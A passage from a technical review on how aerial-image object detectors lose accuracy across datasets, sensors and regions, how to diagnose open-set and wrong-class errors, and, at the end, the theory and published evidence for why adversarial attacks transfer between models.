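The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of this design could achieve. If λ is large, no such model does well in both domains.

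The proof compares h with the best joint model, h\*. On target images, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on target images than on source images, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus the source and target errors of h\*, whose sum is λ.

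Differences in GSD, angle, sensor or season mostly raise the divergence, while conflicting labels raise λ. For example, if one dataset labels cars under ten pixels and another treats them as background, a single model can't match both sets of labels unless it can tell which dataset an image came from by looking at the image.

Nobody can check every pair of models, so in practice people estimate the divergence with a domain classifier. They label each image only by the set it came from, train a second model to tell the sets apart, and measure its error e on images held back from training. The usual estimate is:

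d ≈ 2(1 − 2e)

The estimate ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5), to 2, when it makes no mistakes. The estimate requires no object labels, so an evaluator can compute it as soon as the new images arrive.

The result shows that accuracy could fall on the new images, but it doesn't predict whether it will. If the domain classifier is wrong on 5% of images and the source error is 0.10, the estimated divergence is 1.8 and the bound is 0.10 + 0.90 + λ, which is at least 1. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound allows any outcome. The classifier may also have separated the sets by a colour tint or compression marks that make no difference to finding cars. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) summarises the bound as meaning that a source model generalises less well as the divergence and λ grow, but strictly, larger terms only permit a larger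 loss.

A low estimate does not guarantee a small loss either, because λ may still be high. Measuring λ usually requires some labelled target data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case in which a network trained to represent two domains similarly had a much higher joint error than an ordinary pretrained network. Moreover, the theorem concerns the classification error rate, whereas mAP also depends on how the boxes are ranked and how well they fit. An evaluator who needs to know the loss has to label some of the new images and measure it on them.

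### Setting up a fair comparison

Two datasets rarely have the same classes, so the evaluator must map one list to the other. *GOOD* (2024) merges FAIR1M's 11 aircraft classes into "airplane" and its 9 ship classes into "ship", and sorts its vehicle classes into large and small. This leaves ten classes for training on FAIR1M and testing on DOTA. Only four DOTA classes remain when the test sets are FAIR1M and SODA, a dataset of very small objects, and adding a ship dataset leaves one. *VFM-Guided Semi-Supervised Detection Transformer under Source-Free Constraints for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) uses three classes for xView and DOTA: airplane, storage tank and ship. A cross-dataset mAP can therefore measure accuracy on only a few easy classes.

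Detectors still lose accuracy after the classes are mapped. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) tested detectors on ground-level photographs and counted only the classes that each pair of datasets shared, but scores still fell sharply. A detector trained on Objects365 scored 0.198 on Objects365 test images, 0.046 on COCO and 0.020 on the street scenes of Cityscapes.

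When the images are divided into training and test sets, all tiles from one scene should go into the same set. Sun and colleagues cut FAIR1M into tiles of 1,024 pixels at steps of 256, so neighbouring tiles share three quarters of their area. Splitting these tiles at random would put near copies of training images in the test set. If the test is meant to measure accuracy in new places, all scenes from one place should also go into the same set.

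Vincent, Ponce and Aubry (2024), in *Satellite Image Time Series Semantic Change Detection*, measured how much this decision matters, though for land-cover mapping rather than object detection. They used monthly satellite images of 55 areas around the world from 2018 and 2019. They scored their model by mean IoU (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes such as forest and water. The model scored 0.605 when training and test images came from different parts of the same areas, and 0.617 when it was trained on 2018 and tested on 2019. On areas absent from training, it scored 0.385, even though this arrangement had slightly more training data than the other two.

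An evaluator who split those images within areas would have overestimated accuracy in new areas by 0.22. The loss was smaller on a second dataset, used for tracking buildings, where the score of an existing method, UTAE, fell from 0.671 to 0.630 in new places. A new year had only a small effect, but both years contain every month, so the test doesn't show what happens to a model trained on summer images and used in winter.

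The most useful addition is a reference detector of the same design, trained on the target domain and scored on the same test images. Without it, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the original detector lost accuracy on the new domain or that the test images are hard for every detector.

### Train on one dataset, test on another

Sun and colleagues' published results include such references. They trained one RoI Transformer detector on DOTA and another on FAIR1M, then tested each on both datasets, using three merged classes. The figures are average precision, with mAP in the last column.

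| Test images | Trained on | Airplane | Ship | Vehicle | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | DOTA | 0.903 | 0.813 | 0.719 | 0.812 |
| DOTA | FAIR1M | 0.815 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.674 |
| FAIR1M | FAIR1M | 0.907 | 0.391 | 0.520 | 0.606 |
| FAIR1M | DOTA | 0.810 | 0.337 | 0.451 | 0.532 |

The DOTA detector scored 0.812 on DOTA and 0.532 on FAIR1M, a drop of 0.28. The detector trained on FAIR1M scored only 0.606 on those images, so training on DOTA instead of FAIR1M accounts for about 0.07 of the drop. The other 0.21 reflects how hard the FAIR1M images are for either detector. On DOTA, the FAIR1M detector scored 0.674, which is 0.14 below the DOTA detector's score, though higher than its own 0.606 on FAIR1M.

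Sun and colleagues compared each detector's two scores and concluded that FAIR1M covers the characteristics of DOTA and adds more. Comparing the detectors on the same test images suggests the opposite, because the FAIR1M detector lost about twice as much accuracy on unfamiliar images as the DOTA detector did. *DOTA* (2017), the original paper on that dataset, used the same reasoning to claim that DOTA covers the older UCAS-AOD dataset. It cites gaps of 0.36 and 0.16 between the two datasets and also notes that both detectors scored low on DOTA. Such gaps reflect both the difficulty of the test images and the effect of training on a different dataset.

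The losses also differ by class. On DOTA images, the FAIR1M detector lost 0.20 on ships but only 0.09 on airplanes.

Fang and colleagues tested a change of region with fewer other differences between the sets of images. They trained vehicle detectors on images from New Zealand or from DOTA and tested them on images from Utah. All the images had a GSD of 12.5 cm, after rescaling where necessary, and the only class was small vehicle. The annotations mark only the centre of each vehicle, and a detection counts as correct if its centre lies within about 1.5 m of the mark. The scores are average precision.

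| Detector | Trained on New Zealand, tested on Utah | Trained on DOTA, tested on Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.531 | 0.525 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.632 | 0.576 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.629 | 0.714 |
| ViTDet | 0.557 | 0.504 |

The table has no reference detector trained on full Utah labels, but another result in the study gives a minimum for the loss. A repair method that uses Utah images marked only for whether they contain a vehicle raised Faster R-CNN from 0.525 to 0.755 and YOLOv8 from 0.714 to 0.757. A detector trained on full Utah labels should do at least as well. If so, training on DOTA instead lowered accuracy by at least 0.23 for Faster R-CNN and 0.04 for YOLOv8.

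The better training set also depended on the detector. YOLOv8 did better after training on DOTA, and the other three did better after training on New Zealand. This is consistent with the Ben-David bound, which defines divergence in a way that depends on the model's design. The table does not give the spread over repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Open-vocabulary detectors (discussed in the next section) scored below 0.18 on Utah, and *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) also reports sharp declines on FAIR1M and xView.

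Broader training data seems to help. *LEVIRDet* (2026) describes a detector trained on overhead images with 159 classes of object. It scored an mAP of 0.836, 0.819, 0.804 and 0.736 on four other datasets without any training on them, beating the best competitor on each by 0.01 to 0.05. These scores are far above those in the Utah test, but the classes, images and scoring differ. They are also the highest values from a sweep over thresholds, and someone using the detector on unlabelled images couldn't tell which threshold was best. The training data excluded the test images but may have included other images of the same places.

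### One change of sensor, two different results

The same change of sensor can harm one task and not another. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) mapped clouds and floods rather than detecting objects. They trained on images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, with a GSD of 10 to 20 m, and tested on images from the Kanyini satellite, with a GSD of 75 m. For clouds, mIoU fell by 0.467, to 0.372, but for floods it rose by 0.034, to 0.824.

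No single measure of distance between the two sensors could have predicted both results. The team attributes the loss on clouds mainly to the coarser pixels, along with differences in calibration, noise and the response to each wavelength. After they retrained the last part of the model on labelled Kanyini images, it reached 0.901 on clouds, so the images evidently contain enough information for the task. For floods, the team suggests that Kanyini's sensor may happen to suit the model. The Kanyini flood scenes may also be easier, as DOTA was for the FAIR1M detector.

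The team measured these losses by analysing Kanyini's images on the ground, although the study's title suggests they were measured in orbit. A fault had prevented them from running the model on the satellite. The model did run in orbit on the International Space Station, using scenes uploaded beforehand. That run showed that the model works on such hardware, but gave no evidence of how accurate it is on images from a new sensor.

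### Varying one factor with generated images

Real datasets seldom let an evaluator change one factor while keeping the others fixed. Panev, Jeon and colleagues tried to get around this in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (July 2026) by generating the test images. They listed nine scene types, four seasons and four kinds of weather, along with vehicle numbers, types and colours. A language model turned random combinations into written descriptions, and Google's Imagen 3 turned those into overhead pictures. Another model checked whether each picture matched its description. Since some combinations came out too rarely, the team then edited existing pictures, asking for one attribute to change and everything else to stay. This produced 5,453 images.

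Two vision models proposed 53,885 boxes around vehicles, and a person reviewed each one and accepted 31,519. This procedure removes false boxes but doesn't add missing ones, so a vehicle that both models missed remains unlabelled. If a detector finds that vehicle, the detection is scored as a false alarm.

The team trained Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet on each of three real datasets (DOTA, New Zealand and Utah) and scored the nine detectors by scene type. All nine scored more than one point below their overall score on urban scenes, seven did so on industrial scenes and two on desert scenes. Because the pattern recurs across designs and training sets, a quirk of one detector is unlikely to explain it.

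To test the diagnosis, the team added about 2,000 real images for each weak scene type, from Miami, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and retrained the detectors. Eight of the nine improved noticeably. The ViTDet trained on Utah gained the most, rising from 0.816 to 0.950, while the Faster R-CNN trained on DOTA rose only from 0.938 to 0.947. As a control, the team added the same number of randomly chosen images from New Zealand or COCO to the DOTA detectors' training data. This lowered the scores of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 on most scene types, so the gains did not come just from having more images.

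All of these gains were measured on generated images. Training on real photographs of Miami helps a detector with generated pictures of cities, which is some evidence that the weakness also exists on real images, but the gains don't show how much accuracy the detector would gain in an actual city. The scores also seem too high to estimate real losses. The Faster R-CNN trained on New Zealand scored 0.877 on the generated images, while Fang and colleagues' version scored 0.531 on real images of Utah. The two studies used different tile sizes, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

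The method also controls single factors less completely than claimed. Some edits changed the cars along with the weather, left in vehicles that should have been removed, or had no visible effect. Editing made the distribution of scene types and seasons more even, but that of weather less even. The published diagnosis covers only scene type, and urban scenes differ from rural ones in crowding, shadow and background together. An evaluator could use the method to decide which real images to collect and label first, then measure the accuracy lost on those.

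## Reading the errors: why the wrong classes look reasonable

A drop in mAP can mean either that a detector is missing vehicles or that it is finding them and assigning the wrong class. In the desert test, the xView detector mostly assigned the wrong class, labeling the Jeep a haul truck or a building. The wrong class usually shares something with the object, such as its size, shape or surroundings. Detectors also often miss unfamiliar objects entirely, so the evaluator has to find out which failure is happening and why.

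A misclassified object may be outside the class list, or it may be on the list but seen in an unusual view. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) calls the second kind "unknown knowns". The Jeep was one, because xView has a "small car" class.

### Forced choice among known classes

A two-stage detector ends by converting a raw score z for each class into a probability with the softmax function:

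p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all the known classes plus background, so the probabilities always add up to 1. In this invented example, the region contains a combine harvester, and the detector has no class for harvesters:

| Class | Raw score | exp(raw score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.60 |
| Small car | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
| Building | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
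| Background | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 |

The harvester has a boxy outline, casts a shadow and is about as long as a truck. These features raise the truck score more than the other class scores, and the detector has no class for other wheeled vehicles, so "truck" gets most of the probability.

*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes such a network as forced to choose one of its known classes, which is slightly too strong for a detector with a background class, since it can return no detection. But Dhamija and colleagues point out that a class can appear in the output even when background is more probable. Background often has a higher probability than the correct class even for familiar objects, so these detectors ignore it and report any class whose probability passes a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, the harvester would be reported as both a truck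 (0.60) and a small car (0.13).

Training treats unlabelled objects as background, as *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) also notes. If the training images contained unlabelled harvesters, the detector will probably not detect a new one. If its training images contained no harvesters, the result depends on which learned class the harvester resembles.

Other designs, such as the one-stage detector RetinaNet, give each class an independent probability. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the detector could rate every class low. Dhamija and colleagues write that such detectors still often assign unknown objects to a known class with confidence. Training fixes the boundary of a class only near the training examples, so an object far from all of them can still fall on the "truck" side. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) calls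 the danger of labelling such an object "open space risk".

YOLO's objectness score doesn't solve the problem either. Dhamija and colleagues found that it was high for many unknown objects, although its designers meant it to respond only to known ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite failure in *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*. When objectness is learned only from known classes, it becomes tied to them, and unknown objects score too low. Both failures can happen in one detector if unknown objects that look like known ones score high and the rest score low.

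### Size and surroundings as cues

Vehicles of one type vary little in real size, so their size in pixels is a useful clue to their type when the GSD is constant. In *cofga* (2021), a dataset of aerial images with a GSD of 5 to 15 cm, the pixel areas of small vehicles such as hatchbacks form a single cluster, while those of large vehicles such as buses usually form two or three.

The same clue misleads the detector when the GSD changes. At the earlier rough estimate of 0.08 m per pixel for the desert video, a 4.5 m vehicle is 56 pixels long. In an xView image, 56 pixels is about 17 m, which is nearly four times the length of a car and close to that of the largest mining trucks, so "haul truck" is a sensible label.

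In *You Only Look Twice*, Van Etten (2018) found a similar error in a single detector trained on cars, buildings, boats, airplanes and airports. A runway can be more than 1,000 pixels long, so he shrank the airport images to a quarter of their width before training. A shrunken runway looks much like a highway at normal scale, and the detector reported runways along highways. To fix this, he trained two detectors, one for vehicles and buildings in windows 200 m wide and another for airports in windows 2,500 m wide.

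Extreme changes of scale can make a detector miss every object. Van Etten trained a standard YOLO on COWC cars and ran it on an image he had shrunk from 4,000 pixels across to 416, and it found none of the 1,142 cars.

When the GSD is known, an evaluator can multiply a box's length in pixels by the GSD and compare the result with the real size of the class. Ding and colleagues suggest filtering out misclassified objects this way. An object labelled "haul truck" but only 4.5 m long is almost certainly something else. To check whether size caused the error, the evaluator can shrink the image to the training GSD and see whether the label changes to "small car". Shrinking also removes detail, so a copy blurred by the same amount but left at full size makes a good control.

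The surroundings matter because the features a detector computes for an object also draw on pixels outside its box. Van Etten notes that this context helps networks reject background. It can also lead a detector to associate a class with the ground where its objects usually appear. Haul trucks work on bare earth in mines, and the Jeep was driving over desert.

*Boost UAV-based Ojbect Detection via Scale-Invariant Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Learning* (2024) visualizes what a drone detector's features respond to. Scale-related features responded to zebra crossings and road markings, and an ordinary detector mixed them with the features of the cars and buses. The images show that background gets into the features, but not how often it changes the predicted class.

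An evaluator can measure how the surroundings affect the predicted class by cutting objects out of the new images and pasting them onto other kinds of ground. Pasting leaves an edge that may affect the detector, so the evaluator should also paste some objects onto ground like their own. If the detector labels a Jeep "haul truck" on its original sand and when pasted onto similar sand, but "small car" when pasted onto a street, the surroundings are the likely cause.

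### Class frequencies and the label-shift correction

A detector also learns how common each class is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given image region x is:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x | y) describes what objects of class y look like, and p(y) is how common they are. Suppose each class looks the same in the old and new places, so that only the frequencies differ. Dividing the rule for the new place (the target) by the rule for the old one (the source) cancels p(x | y). The two p(x) terms are the same for every class, so rescaling the results to add up to 1 removes them too. This leaves the label-shift correction:

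p_target(y | x) ∝ p_source(y | x) × p_target(y) / p_source(y)

For example, suppose that 80% of the vehicles in the training images were cars and 20% were trucks, while at a mine 30% are cars and 70% are trucks. The detector gives a blurred vehicle a probability of 0.7 for car and 0.3 for truck. The correction works out as follows:

| Class | Detector's probability | Target ÷ source frequency | Product | Corrected probability |
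|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 0.2625 | 0.20 |
| Truck | 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

The best answer changes from car to truck even though the pixels are the same. A detector that keeps its old frequencies will overreport cars at the mine, mostly among vehicles that are hard to make out. If it had given the vehicle a 0.99 probability of being a car, the correction would lower that only to 0.91.

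The correction requires the class frequencies in the new place, which usually means labelling a sample. It also requires detector scores that behave like real probabilities, and many training methods break this by showing rare classes more often or giving them extra weight. If trucks at the mine look different from those in training, p(x | y) has changed as well, and the correction can make the predictions worse. It also can't add a class that was missing from training, because the source frequency is zero and the ratio is undefined.

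Class frequency doesn't explain every error. Van Etten's training data had 221,336 buildings and 37 airports, which should have made his detector less likely to report airports, but it reported too many. Small cars and buildings are the most common classes in xView, so frequency might have contributed to the predictions of "building" in the desert, but not to those of "haul truck". Size seems to have mattered more in both cases.

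### High scores on unknown objects

Dhamija and colleagues show a Faster R-CNN that labelled an elephant "cow" with a confidence score of 0.96 out of 1 and "horse" with 0.93. The detector had learned the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a collection of ground-level photographs, and elephant is not one of them. In another picture, plain background was labelled "train" with a score of 0.86.

This can happen because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 10 from every raw score in the harvester example leaves the probabilities unchanged. The 0.60 for "truck" therefore measures how much better that class fits than the other options, and a region that fits all of them badly can still get 0.60. The probability can also rise as an object becomes stranger. If the features point in the same direction but are twice as strong, the raw scores roughly double and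 "truck" goes from 0.60 to 0.84. At three times the strength, it reaches 0.94.

Researchers measure the problem with the absolute open-set error, which counts how often a detector assigns a known class to an object labelled as unknown. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) relabelled 890 ground-level images, treating COCO's 80 classes as known and marking 1,853 other objects as unknown. They tested five methods designed to recognise unknown objects, which made between 308 and 4,131 errors each. The highest count is more than twice the number of unknown objects, so it must include multiple boxes on some objects.

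CAT made the most errors but also had the highest mAP on known classes (0.499). The team's own method made the fewest errors and had an mAP of 0.493 or 0.494, depending on the version. Unlike the others, it had learned from a small set of images in which unknown objects were labelled.

The count also depends on how thoroughly the unknown objects are labelled. An earlier version of the dataset had nearly the same number of images but only 433 labelled unknowns, and CAT made 1,343 errors on it. Errors per labelled unknown actually fell from 3.1 to 2.2 with the fuller labels, so a raw count is a poor way to compare two datasets.

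A standard detector gives most unknown objects scores similar to those of background, though, and a minority get scores high enough to cause errors. Zhang, Lu and Betz compared the scores that such a detector gives to known objects, unknown objects and background. On average, the scores of unknown objects would have to move by 0.126 to match those of background, but by 0.405 to match those of known objects.

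Which of these happens depends largely on how closely the object resembles a known class. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based detector. They trained one set of detectors on PASCAL VOC and another on street scenes. For the VOC detectors, they sorted unknown objects into near ones, such as zebras and foxes, which resemble VOC's horses and dogs, and far ones. For the street detectors, all the unknown objects were farther still from the training classes.

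The nearer an unknown object was, the more likely the detectors were to mistake it for a known one. With added methods for flagging unknowns, the detectors correctly identified about 14% of the near objects and 3% to 9% of the farthest, and ignored most of the rest. In one set of images, a Faster R-CNN trained on street scenes returned no boxes for 59% of the pictures.

Errors that look reasonable are also the hardest to catch automatically. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports that a classifier's uncertainty measure can fail when an unknown input closely resembles a known class, because their uncertainty values overlap. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) tries to label overlapping boxes on one object consistently as known or unknown. If the evidence wrongly favours a known class, the method suppresses the "unknown" labels and keeps the wrong class.

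Evidence from overhead images is thinner. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested seven methods on NWPU VHR-10, a set of 650 images with ten classes. The detectors first learned seven of the classes and had to flag objects from the other three (storage tanks, tennis courts and vehicles) as unknown. Depending on the method, they flagged 24% to 55% of these objects and gave a known class to between 0 and 12 of them. The detectors probably missed objects more often than they misnamed them, but all seven methods were built to handle unknown objects, so an ordinary detector may well misname more. The flagged share can also overstate how well a method works because, as *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out, a detector can raise it just by marking a great many boxes as unknown.

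### Detectors that accept any class name

If the fixed list of classes were the only cause of these errors, a detector that can look for any named class should do well on overhead images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (January 2026) tested five such detectors, which had been trained mainly on ground-level photographs and were given no further training. The test used 3,592 images from DIOR, DOTA, FAIR1M and xView, containing 86,558 labelled objects in 80 classes.

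All five detectors received all 80 class names for every image. In further tests, Grounding DINO received only the names of the classes present in each image, 3.2 on average, either together or one at a time. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Detector | Names given | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | All 80 | 0.313 | 0.247 | 0.276 |
| LLMDet | All 80 | 0.441 | 0.073 | 0.125 |
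| YOLOE | All 80 | 0.367 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| YOLO-World | All 80 | 0.421 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Grounding DINO | All 80 | 0.111 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Grounding DINO | Correct names, together | 0.697 | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| Grounding DINO | Correct names, one at a time | 0.604 | 0.039 | 0.074 |

With the shorter list, Grounding DINO's F1 rose about 15-fold. The study concludes that confusion between class names is the main bottleneck, and that the detector can extract the visual features it needs. This is hard to accept, because even when Grounding DINO received only the correct names, it found just 3,409 of the 86,558 objects, or about 4%. Some of the gain in precision is also automatic, since the detector can't report an absent class that isn't on its list.

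Confusion between names matters because the 80 classes include "vehicle" alongside "small car" and "passenger car", so a detector could give a true answer and still be marked wrong. But it can't explain why open-vocabulary detectors scored below 0.18 in the previous section's Utah test, where small vehicle was the only class.

A better explanation, suggested in the study, is that models trained on ground-level images learn to recognise cars by features such as wheels, which are hidden from above. Rewording the class names didn't help. Adding "Aerial view of" to each name raised Grounding DINO's precision to 0.926 but lowered its recall to 0.023, and adding synonyms also lowered recall.

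The test settings probably account for some of the missed objects. The pipeline discarded boxes scoring below 0.35. It also removed the lower-scoring of two same-class boxes if their IoU exceeded 0.1, which can delete correct boxes where cars or ships are close together. However, the study counted a box as correct if it covered enough of the object, a criterion more lenient to oversized boxes than IoU.

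Results also varied between datasets. LLMDet reached an F1 of 0.53 on DIOR, while the study gives 0.12 for FAIR1M. The second figure seems to come from a running total that includes DIOR and DOTA, so the score on FAIR1M alone could be even lower. A closed-set detector can't correctly name an unlisted object because its list of classes is fixed, but removing the list doesn't teach a detector what things look like from above.

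### Sorting the errors

*TIDE* (2020) introduced a widely used tool for sorting a detector's errors. It compares each predicted box with the labelled objects and classifies the error by class and IoU, usually with IoU thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. The causes in the last column are starting points for further checks.

| Error | Rule | What a large share suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No correct box, and no wrong-class or wrong-box error accounts for the object | Objects too small or faint, or a type that training taught the detector to ignore |
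| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5, wrong class | Misleading size, surroundings or class frequencies, or overlapping class definitions |
| Wrong box | Right class, IoU from 0.1 to 0.5 | Different rules for drawing boxes, or objects so small that a slight offset fails |
| False detection | IoU below 0.1 with every labelled object | New kinds of background, or real objects that nobody labelled |

TIDE has two more categories, one for duplicate boxes and one for boxes with both the wrong class and a poor fit. An older scheme counted the second kind as class errors, which would exaggerate confusion between classes on small objects, where a shift of a few pixels can make the fit poor. For example, an xView car is 15 by 6 pixels, and a box displaced by 6 pixels along the car's length has an IoU of only 0.43.

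Wrong-class errors are most informative when broken down by class. If most misclassified cars are labelled haul trucks, the evaluator should measure the boxes in metres and look at the ground around them. If the wrong labels are spread over unrelated classes, the detector is probably no longer picking up the features that identify a car. The evaluator also needs the same breakdown on the original test images for comparison, since the detector may have confused some pairs of classes from the start.

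*Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) provides some evidence that the type of error reflects its cause. Its Faster R-CNN learned from overhead images with incomplete and inaccurate labels. Searching for unlabelled objects during training greatly reduced missed objects, and correcting the training boxes greatly reduced wrong-box errors. But correcting the boxes also reduced missed objects, so the match between error and cause isn't exact.

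A stronger reason for caution comes from *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), which found that most errors that TIDE counts as wrong-box came from the part of the detector that classifies regions, not the part that fits boxes. This could happen if a detector proposes a well-fitting box but scores it as background, so that only a worse one survives. To check whether it did, the evaluator has to inspect the boxes the detector discarded.

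The score cut-off also changes the error counts. Adeniji et al. (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, kept every box scoring at least 0.10 to have as many errors as possible to analyse. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 will produce fewer false detections and more missed objects from the same detector. The evaluator should therefore sort the errors at both a low cut-off and the one planned for use.

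Evaluators need to check false detections by eye, because a box on a boulder and a box on a machine outside the detector's class list both overlap no label. Training on more images of empty desert might fix the first error, but the second requires a new class. If evaluators label unlisted objects as "unknown" before running the analysis, those boxes move into the wrong-class group, where evaluators can see which known class the detector assigns to each kind of object.

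## Testing whether an attack carries over to other data and other models

The errors in the last section occur without an attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the target detector has to prepare a patch on a surrogate model, which may have been trained on images of other places or from other sensors. The patch then works only to the extent that the two models respond similarly to the same pixel changes. In every test in this section, researchers edited image files digitally, so ink, light and distance didn't affect the results.

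### How a step on one model affects another

A model's loss measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, so a small change along the gradient raises the loss more than any other change of the same length. In a transfer attack, the attacker can compute only the surrogate's gradient. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) works out how a step along that gradient affects the target.

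Write g_S for the surrogate's gradient at a given image and g_T for the target's. A step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient is ε g_S / ‖g_S‖, where ‖g_S‖ is the length (norm) of that gradient. If the step is short enough for the target's loss to behave like a straight line, the loss rises by the dot product of the step and g_T:

rise in loss ≈ ε (g_S · g_T) / ‖g_S‖ = ε ‖g_T‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the two are the same, so the cosine is 1 and the rise is ε‖g_T‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box rise that carries over.

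In an invented example, the step is 0.5 and the target's gradient has length 2. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the target gives the right class, so a starting loss of 0.1 means a probability of 0.90.

| Attack made on | Cosine | Rise in loss | Probability of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| A well-aligned surrogate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
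| A poorly aligned surrogate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

When the cosine between the source and target models' gradients is 0.8, the attack does nearly as much harm as a white-box attack. When it is 0.2, the target will probably still choose the right class. But if the second target's gradient were four times as long, its loss would also rise by 0.8. A patch may therefore transfer well because the target closely matches the source model or because the target is very sensitive.

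A cosine of 0.2 is still far above chance. A patch 160 pixels square with three colour values per pixel has 76,800 values, and two random directions among that many typically have a cosine of about 0.004. This is why a faint pattern from a rather different model can still do harm when faint random noise does little.

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits, using classifiers that told 8 from 9. They trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on another 5,900. Transfer attacks came closer to doing as much damage as white-box attacks when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the images did about as well. Both sets of images came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test a change of domain.

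The formula is also limited because it describes a small step on one image, whereas a patch changes a few pixels a great deal and has to work on many images. White-box damage isn't a strict upper limit on the damage a transferred attack can do. Demontis and colleagues cite cases in which an attack made on a surrogate did more harm to the target than one made on the target itself, because the search on the target had stopped at a poor solution.

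### Fragile features that models share

The formula doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models learn the same fragile features from similar data. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it stays useful after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. A fragile feature is useful but not robust. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by making a change too faint for a person to notice.

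To show that such features exist, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on ordinary ones.

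| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for every image of a class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, everything a person can see in the pictures suggests the wrong class, so the classifier must have learned from the faint alterations. Those alterations evidently contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images and help classify them.

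Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on the last of these sets. The better a design then scored on ordinary images, the more often attacks made on another network, a ResNet-50, fooled a normally trained model of that design. This fits the idea that transfer depends on learning the same fragile features, but only five designs were tested, and all were classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite an attack by Nakkiran that doesn't exploit such features and doesn't transfer.

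The two accounts are compatible, since shared features would be one reason for aligned gradients, but only the shared-features account gives a prediction for what happens when the training data change. Under the gradient account, any loss of transfer must appear as a lower cosine between the two models' gradients or a less sensitive target model. An evaluator who has both models can measure both quantities.

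The shared-features account implies that some changes of data weaken an attack more than others. A car has different fine detail at 0.3 m per pixel than at 0.1 m, so detectors trained at these two resolutions probably rely on different fragile features, and a patch made against one should work less well against the other. Two datasets that both draw on Google Earth share more of this detail, so a patch should lose less of its effect between them. If some fragile features, such as certain repeated textures, occur in nearly all images, an attack on those features could still work after a large change of domain.

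Models can differ even when they are trained on the same data. For *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), Katzir and Elovici trained one surrogate model and 100 target models on the same handwritten digits, with the same design and training method, varying only the random starting values. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images and recorded the share of target models that each version fooled.

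That share had a standard deviation of 0.02 among versions of the same image and 0.18 across the whole set. Transfer therefore depended far more on the starting image than on the version, so an evaluator learns more from attacking many images once than a few images many times.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is no use to an attacker who must not fail, because nobody can predict whether a particular example will work. However, their method placed the altered images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight difference in the target model undoes the attack. Demontis and colleagues note that examples misclassified with high confidence transfer better. Unpredictability also does little to stop an attacker who loses nothing by failing and can try again.

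### Evidence from ordinary photographs

Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, report the best-known evidence that attacks survive a change of domain. They trained a generator, a network that slightly alters any image, to make a fixed classifier err on paintings, comics or chest X-rays. They then applied the generator to images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects, and measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes.

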